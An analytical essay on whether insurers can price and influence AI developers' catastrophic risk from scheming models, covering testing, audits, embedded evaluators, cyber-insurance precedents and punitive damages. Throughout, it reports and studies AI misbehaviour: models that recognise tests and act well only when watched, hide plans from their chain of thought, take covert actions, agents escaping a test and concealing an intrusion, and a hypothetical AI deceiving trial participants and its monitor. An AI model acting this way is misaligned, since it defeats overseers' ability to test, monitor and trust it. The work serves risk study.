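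Actuaries can model losses that tend to occur together, but they need data to estimate how strong the links are. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, finds no such data for AI catastrophes and concludes that insurers can only borrow figures from events such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. Because those events are accidents, the borrowed figures might understate how closely losses would coincide if copies of a scheming model all held back until the same opportunity arose.

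An insurer that covers only the developer avoids part of this problem, because all the harm falls under one policy with one limit. But many insurers sell several kinds of cover, so in the hospital case one insurer could owe money on both the developer's liability policy and the cyber policies of a dozen hospitals.

### When one loss outweighs all the others

Some kinds of loss have a heavy tail, which means that rare but very large losses make up much of the average. Suppose a developer's models cause $100 million of harm in a typical year and also have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. That risk adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, ten times as much as all the other harm combined.

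Suppose AI systems cause $100 million in ordinary losses each year and also have a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. There is a 95% chance that 50 years of claims records will not include the disaster. An actuary who averaged those records would estimate the expected annual loss at $100 million, when it is actually $1.1 billion. If the disaster happened once in the 50 years, the average would be about $20 billion, which is far too high.

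Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents could develop a heavy tail if companies do little to control extreme risks. They cite a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits and experts' warnings about systems with misaligned goals. An insurer facing a heavy tail must hold much more capital for the same expected loss, and it passes the cost of that capital on in premiums.

A policy limit solves the insurer's problem by capping what it pays in a disaster. But the premium then barely reflects the disaster, which is why the discounts in the earlier money example were so small.

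### Where testing can replace claims

For frequent errors, an insurer can use tests instead of claims, as with the refund agent described earlier. The sample-size formula works for requests as well as for years. If one version of that agent makes mistakes on 0.2% of requests and another on 0.1%, 18,500 test requests per version would be enough to tell them apart. The agent's customers send that many requests in about five weeks.

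Testing works only if the agent treats a test request like a real one, and a scheming model that recognised a test would not treat it that way. Suppose a model passes 3 million tests. If it can't tell the tests from real work, the rule of three lets an insurer be 95% confident that the chance of misbehaviour on any request is below one in a million. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only 30,000 count and the upper bound rises to one in 10,000. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves in real use. The insurer would not know how many tests the model had recognised, and a model hiding its aims would presumably try to hide this as well.

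The insurer also has a sample of only one model, however many tests it runs. Ten thousand vans give ten thousand separate chances to observe a crash. But a hidden aim that comes from training is likely to be present in every copy of a model or in none, so repeated tests all examine the result of a single training run.

Tests are still useful for misalignment that a model doesn't conceal. Anthropic's experiment with exploitable training tasks found a clear difference in conduct, and an insurer could reasonably use such a result to price the risk of reckless behaviour without waiting for a disaster. But the insurer would be guessing how much the same repairs reduce the risk of scheming.

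### Gallagher Re's warning

Gallagher Re's June 2026 report raised a more basic difficulty, which is that insurers may be unable to test the most capable models at all. *Anthropic's Fourth Way* (Pocock, 2026) used the example of Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to vetted partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos and published the results, but Pocock, who heads cyber security at Gallagher Re, wanted insurers to have wider independent access. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) quotes him: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced."

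The report was also critical of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) lists five complaints:

- Benchmarks measure what a model can do, and a model with a high score can still invent facts or misread instructions.
- Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.
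- Narrow tests encourage developers to build similar models, which increases accumulation risk.
- Nobody measures whether a failure would affect many customers at once.
- Users can give a model an effectively endless variety of inputs, and fixed safeguards can't cover them all.

Top scores have bunched near the maximum, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 95% on a test of advanced science. Cost is a smaller obstacle than access. Running one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, a small fraction of the premium on a $50 million policy.

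Gallagher Re's complaints are reasonable for an insurer whose customers rent models. They matter less for an insurer that covers Anthropic, because that insurer could ask for private access as a condition of cover. None of the five complaints concerns a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, so insurers couldn't price the risk of scheming even with better benchmarks and open access. Anthropic restricted Mythos as a precaution, so an insurer that charges more for any model it can't examine would also be penalising a developer for taking care.

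### How insurers price other rare disasters

Insurers do cover events that have hardly ever happened. Trout explains that when claims are too sparse, insurers build causal models, which estimate a loss from the steps that would lead to it. A hurricane model, for example, simulates thousands of storms, estimates the wind at each insured building and adds up the damage. It can price a storm stronger than any on record.

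An insurer could try the same approach with scheming. Suppose its experts put the chance that a developer's model acquires a hidden aim at 5% a year, the chance that the developer fails to notice at 30%, the chance that the model then gets an opportunity to act at 10%, and the chance that its action causes a catastrophe at 30%. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.045%. A training choice that halved the first figure would halve this risk and earn the developer a discount.

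Errors in the four estimates multiply too. If all four were three times too low, the true risk would be 3.6%, and if all four were three times too high, it would be about 0.0006%. Meteorologists can check each step of a hurricane model against real storms and real roofs, but nobody has comparable observations for any of the four steps here. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices the failures of AI agents from invented scenarios. It uses real cyber and software losses to check whether its figures are a plausible size, but not to estimate how often failures will happen.

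Trout reviewed insurers' record on four kinds of catastrophe, and the record on cyber risk is the most encouraging. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' loss ratio for the year was only 32.4%. A faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that insurers had priced the total risk fairly well, though exclusions and low limits had protected them from the worst outcomes. He adds that these results are little guide to whether insurers charged each customer the right price. That limits their relevance here, because a developer considering a safer training method needs its own policy to be priced correctly.

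How well insurers fared in the COVID-19 pandemic depended on what they covered. Life insurers had planned for pandemics for years and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses, in some cases because courts ruled that the exclusions they relied on did not apply. Cyber insurers were also unprepared for the jump in claims in 2020 and 2021, when criminals took advantage of the sudden move to working from home.

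Nuclear power is the closest parallel to a rare AI disaster. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

This is Trout's best evidence, but it has two weaknesses. The 1975 report preceded the Three Mile Island accident and the 1981 study followed it, so the insurers may have been reacting to an accident that the government's experts had not seen. A premium also includes a loading, and the premium alone doesn't show whether insurers estimated a high risk or added a large loading for uncertainty. Insurers also inspect each reactor, and a reactor doesn't run differently because an inspector is present.

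Insurers did worst with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary business policies at no extra charge, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion of about $80 billion in total damage. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Companies have since built models of terrorism risk, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

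### Whether scheming is a risk that insurers recognise

Trout uses these cases to distinguish risks that insurers know about but can't measure well, which they price competently, from risks they haven't thought of, which can ruin them. The distinction rests on only four cases and partly on hindsight. For example, insurers knew about terrorism in 2000, but they had not imagined an attack on the scale of September 11 and did not charge for the risk of smaller ones.

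By the end of 2026, insurers are almost certainly aware of scheming. Trout and colleagues discuss misaligned systems in a paper written for the industry, and Reuters found that cyber insurers were reviewing their policies because of rogue agents. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, considers which policies would cover the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, broken into the platform and, by some accounts, tried to conceal what they were doing. They were pursuing an assigned task, so this was probably not scheming in the strict sense, but it was similar enough for underwriters to take notice.

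A specialist insurer that covers a frontier developer would therefore recognise the risk, but the hospitals' insurers might not. They resemble the cyber insurers of 2019, who knew that pandemics happened but had no reason to connect one with their policies.

Recognition may also help less with scheming than it did with reactors. Trout argues that insurers struggle to predict which precautions will work against terrorism partly because terrorists change their tactics. A scheming model could similarly adapt to whatever test the insurer relied on. In that respect, scheming is more like terrorism, where risk models remain very uncertain, than nuclear power, where insurers did best.

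### What a charge for uncertainty does to the discount

When insurers can't estimate a probability with confidence, they usually add a charge that economists call an ambiguity loading. Trout says that early prices for new risks tend to be high for this reason. Pocock warned in comments to Mixides that insurers could do the same with AI, "loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk".

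Whether a high premium leaves more room for a discount depends on how the insurer calculates the loading. Suppose a developer wants a $100 million policy, and the insurer's best guess is that safer training would cut the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.2% to 0.1%. The table leaves out ordinary expenses and profit.

| How the insurer allows for uncertainty | Premium with ordinary training | Premium with safer training | Discount |
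|---|---|---|---|
| It adds nothing | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| It charges five times the expected loss | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| It adds a flat $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| It assumes the worst plausible risk, 1% in both cases | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | None |

The catastrophe bonds described earlier follow the second row, but this assumes that the insurer or investor trusts its own estimate of what the training achieves. A cautious insurer has more reason to follow the last row, because it has no claims records and a scheming model might recognise the tests. It may accept that the safer method probably helps but still be unable to show that the worst case has improved.

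The insurer might even charge more for the safer method if it were new and the ordinary one familiar, because the new method would seem more uncertain.

An insurer that can't calculate a discount for a training method can still influence training by refusing to cover developers that don't use the method, much as cyber insurers require customers to protect their accounts with more than a password. The insurer would need good reason to think the method worked and a way to check that the developer had used it.

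## Whether cover can depend on training that insurers cannot see

Knowing that a developer used a training method meant to be safer is little use to an insurer that doesn't know whether the method works, and vice versa. For example, an insurer could observe an entire training run without learning whether shorter tasks reduce scheming, or be certain that repairing faulty tasks works without being able to tell whether the developer had repaired them.

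### Hidden action

A warehouse owner installs sprinklers and gets an insurance discount, then shuts the valve after the inspector leaves because the pipes are dripping on the stock. The insurer keeps charging the lower premium, though the sprinklers no longer protect the building. Economists call this hidden action because the insurer can't see what the owner does, even though it changes how much the insurer will probably have to pay.

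An inspector can return to test a valve, but nobody can tell from the numbers that make up a finished AI model whether a grader saw the model's reasoning during training. The proof is in the developer's own records, if the developer kept them.

A little algebra shows how much checking an insurer needs. Say the safer method costs the developer C a year and earns a discount of D. A developer that claims the discount without doing the work has a chance d of getting caught. It then has to repay the discount and pay a penalty P. An honest developer gains D − C, and a dishonest one expects to gain (1 − d) × D − d × P. Honesty pays better when:

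C < d × (D + P)

If the method costs $2 million, the discount is $3 million and there is no extra penalty, the insurer has to catch two out of every three false claims. If it catches only one in ten, it needs a penalty of more than $17 million. At that same detection rate, the discount and penalty together would have to exceed $7 billion for the $700 million method in the earlier money example. So an insurer might deter false claims about cheap precautions with occasional checks, but expensive ones need near-certain detection or enormous penalties.

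### What an insurance contract can do about it

Insurers have dealt for centuries with policyholders' actions that they cannot observe, and they have several tools besides the discount. The simplest is to make the precaution a condition of cover. Cyber insurers do this with multi-factor authentication, which requires users to provide something besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Trout imagines AI insurers requiring protection against malicious instructions hidden in a model's inputs. But a condition affects only developers that want the policy, and somebody still has to check that they meet it.

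A milder version makes only part of the cover depend on the precaution. Taft's *Policyholder Files Suit for Cyber Attack* describes a company whose insurer quoted a policy with a low limit on ransom payments and offered to remove that limit if the company put multi-factor authentication on its systems. Hackers then attacked, the company paid a ransom, and the two sides went to court. The company said it had the authentication and that the low limit had never become part of its policy. A term like this may work well until there is a claim, when each side has a strong reason to remember the facts differently.

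A warranty is a promise, written into the policy, that a stated fact is true and will stay true. It suits training better than a statement on an application form, because a developer may start several new runs after the policy begins. But warranties are strict, so a developer could lose its cover for breaking the promise by accident in one run out of hundreds, just as it could if it had never meant to keep the promise.

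Audits and monitoring address the problem directly by letting insurers see more of what the insured party does. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer once they were monitored. A cheap device can record speed and braking, but auditing a training run takes people who understand reinforcement learning, and most of them work for AI developers. Insurance executives told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A frontier developer with a policy that large might therefore get a serious audit, but the largest specialist AI policies are half that size.

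A deductible gives the policyholder some reason to take care even if the insurer can't observe its training, because the policyholder pays the first part of any loss. For a rare disaster that reason is very small. If a developer had to pay the first $50 million, a training method that cut the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage point would save it an average of $50,000 a year in deductible payments. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that a deductible is simply an absence of insurance. Trout thinks even small deductibles can change behaviour more than their size suggests, but the experiment he cites concerned health insurance, where people face the deductible often enough to think about it.

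The last tool is rescission, in which the insurer cancels a policy back to its start date because the applicant made a false statement. A 2022 dispute shows how it works.

### A false statement about passwords

In March 2022 the chief executive of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics maker in Decatur, Illinois, signed a form for the insurer Travelers about multi-factor authentication. Hackers had broken into the company in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password. ICS disclosed that attack in its application and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

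JD Supra (2022) reports that ICS's chief executive confirmed on the form that the company would require multi-factor authentication for email, for remote access, and for administrators' access to servers, backups and the rest of the network. Travelers issued a policy, which Reed Smith (2022) puts at $1 million, and cover began on 4 April. In May criminals infected an ICS server with ransomware. Travelers said its investigation of the claim found that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. Travelers refunded the premium and asked a federal court to rescind the policy.

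No judge decided who was right. In August the two sides jointly asked the court to declare the policy "null and void, from its inception", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported, and each paid its own costs. The case therefore shows that an insurer can get a policyholder to agree to void a policy by threatening to prove that a statement was false, but it sets no precedent about what the insurer would have had to prove.

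Lockton, an insurance broker, explains in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully* that an American insurer can usually rescind a policy over a false statement in the application, even if the applicant made an honest mistake. The statement has to concern something that mattered to the insurer's decision to accept the risk, but it doesn't have to concern the cause of the loss. Lockton says insurers increasingly raise wrong answers on application forms when a claim arrives.

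Rescission is a poor way to control training because the insurer may discover a false answer only after a loss. Travelers learned the truth only because ICS was attacked. If the criminals had chosen another company, ICS might have renewed the policy for years with the same mistake on the form. In catastrophic scheming, the event that prompts the investigation could be the disaster the insurer hoped to prevent.

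The penalty was also light, since ICS lost its cover but got its premium back. Suppose a developer has a $50 million policy, a 0.3% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, and a 50% chance that the insurer would then discover a false statement about training. Lying would cost that developer an expected $75,000 a year, which is very little compared with the cost of most training choices. Victims are the most exposed, because the agreement in the ICS case left no cover for "any person or entity". If a developer couldn't pay its victims itself, a rescinded policy would leave them with less than if the insurer had never asked about training.

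Dark Reading's *Cyber insurers clamp down on clients self attestation of security controls* suggested that the case might push insurers to rely less on what applicants say about themselves. AI insurers would be sensible to learn the same lesson before they write their first questionnaire about training.

### The same statement about training

If a developer has a rule of keeping written reasoning out of the reward, the form might ask its chief executive to confirm that no system contributing to the model's reward had access to the model's chain of thought. Anthropic discovered only afterwards that some of its runs had broken this rule, so an honest executive there could have signed a false statement. Under the law Lockton describes, an insurer could then have tried to rescind the policy, provided it would have refused to insure the company had it known.

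A competent lawyer would try to soften the wording. The executive might offer to say only that the statement is true to the best of the company's knowledge, which gives the company a reason not to investigate closely. Or the company might say that it has a policy of keeping reasoning out of the reward, which would be true even if every training run broke that policy.

The ICS form also shows that a company can have a control without using it everywhere it is needed. ICS used multi-factor authentication, but not on the server that the criminals attacked. Similarly, a developer could hide the chain of thought from its graders, but then select the attempts with the most innocent-looking reasoning and train the next version of the model to imitate them. The model may then learn to leave its plans out of its chain of thought, even though no grader has seen any reasoning.

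A better promise would be for the developer to keep a complete record of the text each grader received, and to let an outsider search it whenever the insurer asked. An accidental breach would then appear in that record, and the contract could require the developer to fix and report it instead of putting the whole policy at risk. Such a promise would suit written reasoning well, but it would be harder to draft for the other training choices.

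### What an outsider could check

The table compares four sources of evidence for each training choice. The entries are judgements, and a developer with poor records would score worse throughout.

| Training choice | Logs | Reward code | Staff testimony | Model behaviour | How to satisfy the wording and miss the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping written reasoning out of the reward | Strong: they show what each grader received | Strong: it shows what each grader was supposed to receive | Useful for finding exceptions | Weak: innocent-looking reasoning proves little | Fairly easy: select training examples by their reasoning instead of scoring it |
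| Training directly against covert behaviour | Moderate: they show how much training took place | Moderate: it shows what earned a reward | Useful: staff may know whether they trust the result | Moderate, but weak if the model recognises tests | Very easy: train until the model passes the insurer's test |
| Removing or repairing tasks that reward cheating | Strong for tasks the developer flagged | Moderate: a reader can find loopholes, but only task by task | Strong: staff know which defects they left alone | Moderate: recklessness often shows in tests | Easy: search less thoroughly, so that there is less to repair |
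| Limiting reinforcement learning on long autonomous tasks | Strong: they show the length of each task | Weak | Useful for learning why managers allowed exceptions | Weak | Easy: divide one long task into linked short ones |

The first choice would probably be the easiest for an insurer to verify, since logs and code could settle most of the question. But how easily a choice can be verified is unrelated to how much it reduces risk. The best evidence that a training choice affects conduct comes from Anthropic's experiment with faulty tasks, and to verify that kind of choice, an insurer would have to judge how thoroughly the developer had looked for faults. A company that examined every task and found 1,000 defects might look worse than one that examined a tenth of its tasks and found 50.

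Staff can fill some of these gaps by explaining what logs leave out, but only if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an insurer that relied on interviews would want a written promise from the developer not to punish candid answers.

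### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders had almost no chance of seeing this evidence. That began to change in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

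Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Insurers should care about this as much as the public does, because an evaluator that hopes to sell the developer something else has a reason to be lenient.

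OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert its safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
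- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would reveal the attempt.

The first claim is very close to what an insurer would want to know. Apollo will see much of the evidence in the table, including training data, saved versions of models from partway through training, and records of when OpenAI intervened in a run. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish something it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding.

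Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators won't have the same access as an employee. Time may be a bigger limitation for insurance, since a four-month study can describe training only up to the day it ends, while a one-year policy also has to cover models that the developer starts training later.

Redaction is also a practical problem. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data to see how quickly the company's research was accelerating. Anthropic supplied the data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,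 accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors speed up.

An insurer could get round this by signing a confidentiality agreement and reading the full report. Better still, it could require the developer to give an evaluator access as a condition of cover, and use the evaluator's findings instead of doing its own audit. That would also help evaluators, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes as dependent on the goodwill of the companies they assess. An evaluator would have more leverage if its departure ended the developer's insurance, at least when the developer needed the policy.

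Legislatures may eventually expand this access. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, but these would help insurers assess training only if auditors had to examine training records as well as a developer's published safety plans.

### Whether safer training really makes a model safer

An insurer with full access to the logs would know what the developer did, but it would still need evidence that the method lowers the risk of scheming. Apollo and OpenAI published the most relevant experiment in September 2025.

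OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* looks for covert actions because they can be counted, and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Several leading models of the time took covert actions in tests, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The researchers then trained o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, in which a model learns written rules, here against lying and covert behaviour, and reasons about them before it acts. They tested the trained models in situations that differed from those used in training.

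eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports that covert actions fell from about 13% of cases to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a roughly thirtyfold reduction in each model.

But the models often recognised that they were being tested. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers showed that this recognition itself lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at spotting tests, or more careful when they spotted one. The researchers acknowledged, in a passage quoted by eWeek, that training might remove scheming or only teach a model to hide it, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside".

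An insurer can work out how much this matters. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share r of them, then:

measured rate = (1 − r) × real rate

A measured rate of 0.4% means a real rate of 0.8% if the model recognises half the tests, and 4% if it recognises nine out of ten. If it recognises about 97%, the real rate is 13% and the training has only made the model better at recognising tests. That extreme is unlikely, partly because the untrained models recognised some tests too. But the discount an insurer could justify depends almost entirely on r, the share of tests the model recognises, which the insurer doesn't know.

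The experiment also measured small deceptions that had already happened, whereas the insurer cares about a model that waits for years and then causes a catastrophe. A method that reduces the small deceptions might well make the large one less likely, but it might also do nothing for a model that had learned to deceive only when it mattered. A summary of a talk on the research, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), lists the fact that scheming is deceptive among the reasons it is hard to train against.

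Later work has made the problem look harder. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that, in models built for the study, a reward that did not favour scheming could still strengthen a tendency to comply only when watched. An insurer inspecting such a reward would have found nothing obviously wrong.

The 2025 result still has some use to an underwriter because it shows that developers can change how often a model deceives people in situations resembling the tests. An insurer covering everyday failures of AI agents should probably pay for that. For catastrophic cover, the evidence supports requiring such training as a precaution much better than it supports any particular discount. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping control of AI systems, told NPR it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings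 of the tests.

### Rewarding the part that shows

An insurer that offers a discount to any developer whose models score below 1% for covert actions can make matters worse, because the score is an imperfect measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in a 1991 paper. When an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a school that pays teachers according to exam results may get better results but less of everything that exams leave out.

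A developer's safety team faces a similar choice. In this invented case it has ten researchers. Of these, x work on lowering the score in the insurer's test, and y look for loopholes in training tasks, which the insurer can't observe. The developer gets some benefit from each kind of work even without insurance, and each extra researcher adds less than the one before. In millions of dollars a year, its benefit is:

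10√x + 10√y

The best division is five researchers on each. If the insurer then offers a discount that doubles the reward for a good test score, the developer's benefit becomes 20√x + 10√y, and the best division becomes eight researchers on the test score and two on the other task.

Whether that is harmful depends on which work prevents more damage. If the search for loopholes is much more valuable to the public, so that the expected loss avoided is 5√x + 40√y, the discount reduces the loss avoided from about $101 million a year to $71 million. In that case the insurer's discount has made the model more dangerous, even though the score the insurer sees has improved.

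The argument depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, and so are computing power and time before a release. If the developer could hire as many good researchers as it liked at the same salary, it would add some to the test work and leave five looking for loopholes. The effect would also be mild if researchers working on the test found loopholes along the way.

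Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best with weak rewards, or none, for the part of the work it can measure. For an insurer, that suggests a flat premium combined with conditions, such as a minimum number of staff assigned to reviewing training tasks. It also suggests changing the tests often enough that no one can prepare for them. Conditions can distort effort too, because a developer could assign the required staff but have them review very little. But a minimum requirement stops influencing effort once the developer has met it, whereas a discount that grows with the test score keeps rewarding work on the test.

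### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have had both problems for more than 20 years. They can't see an insured company's computers properly, and they often don't know which precautions work. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 survey in which companies that had a breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating it.

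In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help this market grow. The department hoped insurers would learn from their claims which defences worked, then reward customers for adopting them. It also expected insurers to respond to new threats much faster than a regulator could, because policies come up for renewal every year.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers did expand, but they never worked out which defences deserved a discount. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication, but not that the encryption was done badly or that some old accounts had been missed. Better inspections would have cost money and annoyed customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep the process light. So most insurers set premiums by revenue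 and industry, and a company that spent more on security could expect little or no reduction in its premium.

Insurers couldn't correct this from their claims files, because their lawyers had sometimes kept them from recording which safeguards were in place. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the government. Schwarcz and Wolff think this could have happened 20 years earlier if officials hadn't waited for insurers to collect the data.

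Trout accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurance has since improved. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, often with help from the cloud companies that host them, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. They have also come to agree on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. He thinks this shows that insurers can find durable precautions and insist on them even when they can't price each customer's risk accurately.

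Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, goes further and credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication normal. She expects that insurers could likewise reward AI companies for being more open about their data and training. It is hard to know how much credit insurers deserve. JD Supra links many of their requirements to the attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, America's largest oil pipeline, in May 2021, and an attack that famous must have frightened plenty of companies into improving their security on their own. But CSIS describes AI insurers as regulating by withdrawal, because so far they have mostly excluded AI instead of setting standards for covering it.

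There is good evidence that multi-factor authentication works, so insurers who required it were asking for a useful control. A year-long study by Google and two universities, cited by JD Supra, found that it blocked 100% of automated attacks on Google accounts, 99% of bulk phishing attacks (mass emails that trick people into revealing passwords) and 66% of targeted attacks. The figure for targeted attacks is more relevant to a determined adversary. The study counted attacks on individual accounts and doesn't show how much the insurers' requirement reduced claims.

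To find that out, a researcher would compare the claims of similar companies with and without the control. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that companies with one good defence tend to have others, and for companies like ICS, which would be counted as having the control because they said so on their forms. The missing records matter most for this comparison. The Google study supports Trout's view that a condition can require something worthwhile, but it doesn't address Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers can't tell which of a dozen sensible requirements matters most.

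The two sides also interpret the jump in ransomware claims differently. Schwarcz and Wolff date it to 2019 and 2020 and take it as proof that insurers did not understand the risk, since insurers had to double or triple many premiums. Trout blames the pandemic and points out that premiums and losses later returned to their earlier levels. That return supports him, but if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that the rise began in 2019, lockdowns in 2020 can't explain it.

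Trout would address the trouble with lawyers by changing the law. If companies have to disclose incidents, and victims don't have to prove carelessness, companies gain less by hiding what went wrong. His example is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay for injuries at work from the 1910s onwards. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed a great deal in those years, so insurers can't take credit for the whole improvement. But in this case, at least, inspecting factories was a better investment for insurers than arguing about fault.

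None of the recent improvements in cyber insurance carries over easily to training. Continuous scanning works because many weaknesses are visible from the internet or from a cloud company's systems, but nobody can scan a training reward from outside. Multi-factor authentication also had a measured benefit. The closest equivalent for scheming is the 2025 experiment, and it is uncertain what the models in that experiment recognised.

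Trout argues that premiums based on a company's size could slow a reckless industry down even if they don't depend on training. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that such premiums can keep insurers solvent, but doubt that they make customers any safer.

Both could be right, but at the prices estimated earlier, even $2 billion of catastrophic cover would cost a developer with $70 billion in sales less than 0.3% of its revenue, and few companies would delay a product over that. An insurer could match the premium more closely to the risk by basing it on the amount of computing a developer uses for long autonomous tasks, which the insurer could check in the logs. This would charge directly for one of the four training choices, and the developer would have a reason to split long tasks into linked short ones to lower its premium.

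## Punitive damages for near misses

An insurer has to price the risk of a catastrophe before anything has gone wrong, while a court can act after the catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay. Weil, who argued earlier for strict liability, proposes that courts also act after near misses, when an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse. Courts would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

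### How large the award would be

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinital trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

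An extra $2 billion is enough only if an incident like this was almost certain to happen. If most systems with the same fault would run for years without exposing it, most developers taking the risk would never pay, so those that did would have to pay more. Weil said in an interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that courts should spread the uninsurable risk across the cases in which they can collect. In its simplest form, that means:

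award per incident = R ÷ m

R is the expected cost per year of the uninsurable catastrophe, and m is the chance per year of a related incident that the developer can afford to pay for. If R is $1 billion and m is 5%, the award is R/m, or $20 billion. The developer then expects to pay $1 billion a year (5% of $20 billion), which equals the expected cost it was imposing on others.

Someone also has to decide how large a loss must be to count as uninsurable. Weil used a threshold of $1 trillion in his original paper, but he told AXRP that insurance policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had bought more coverage.

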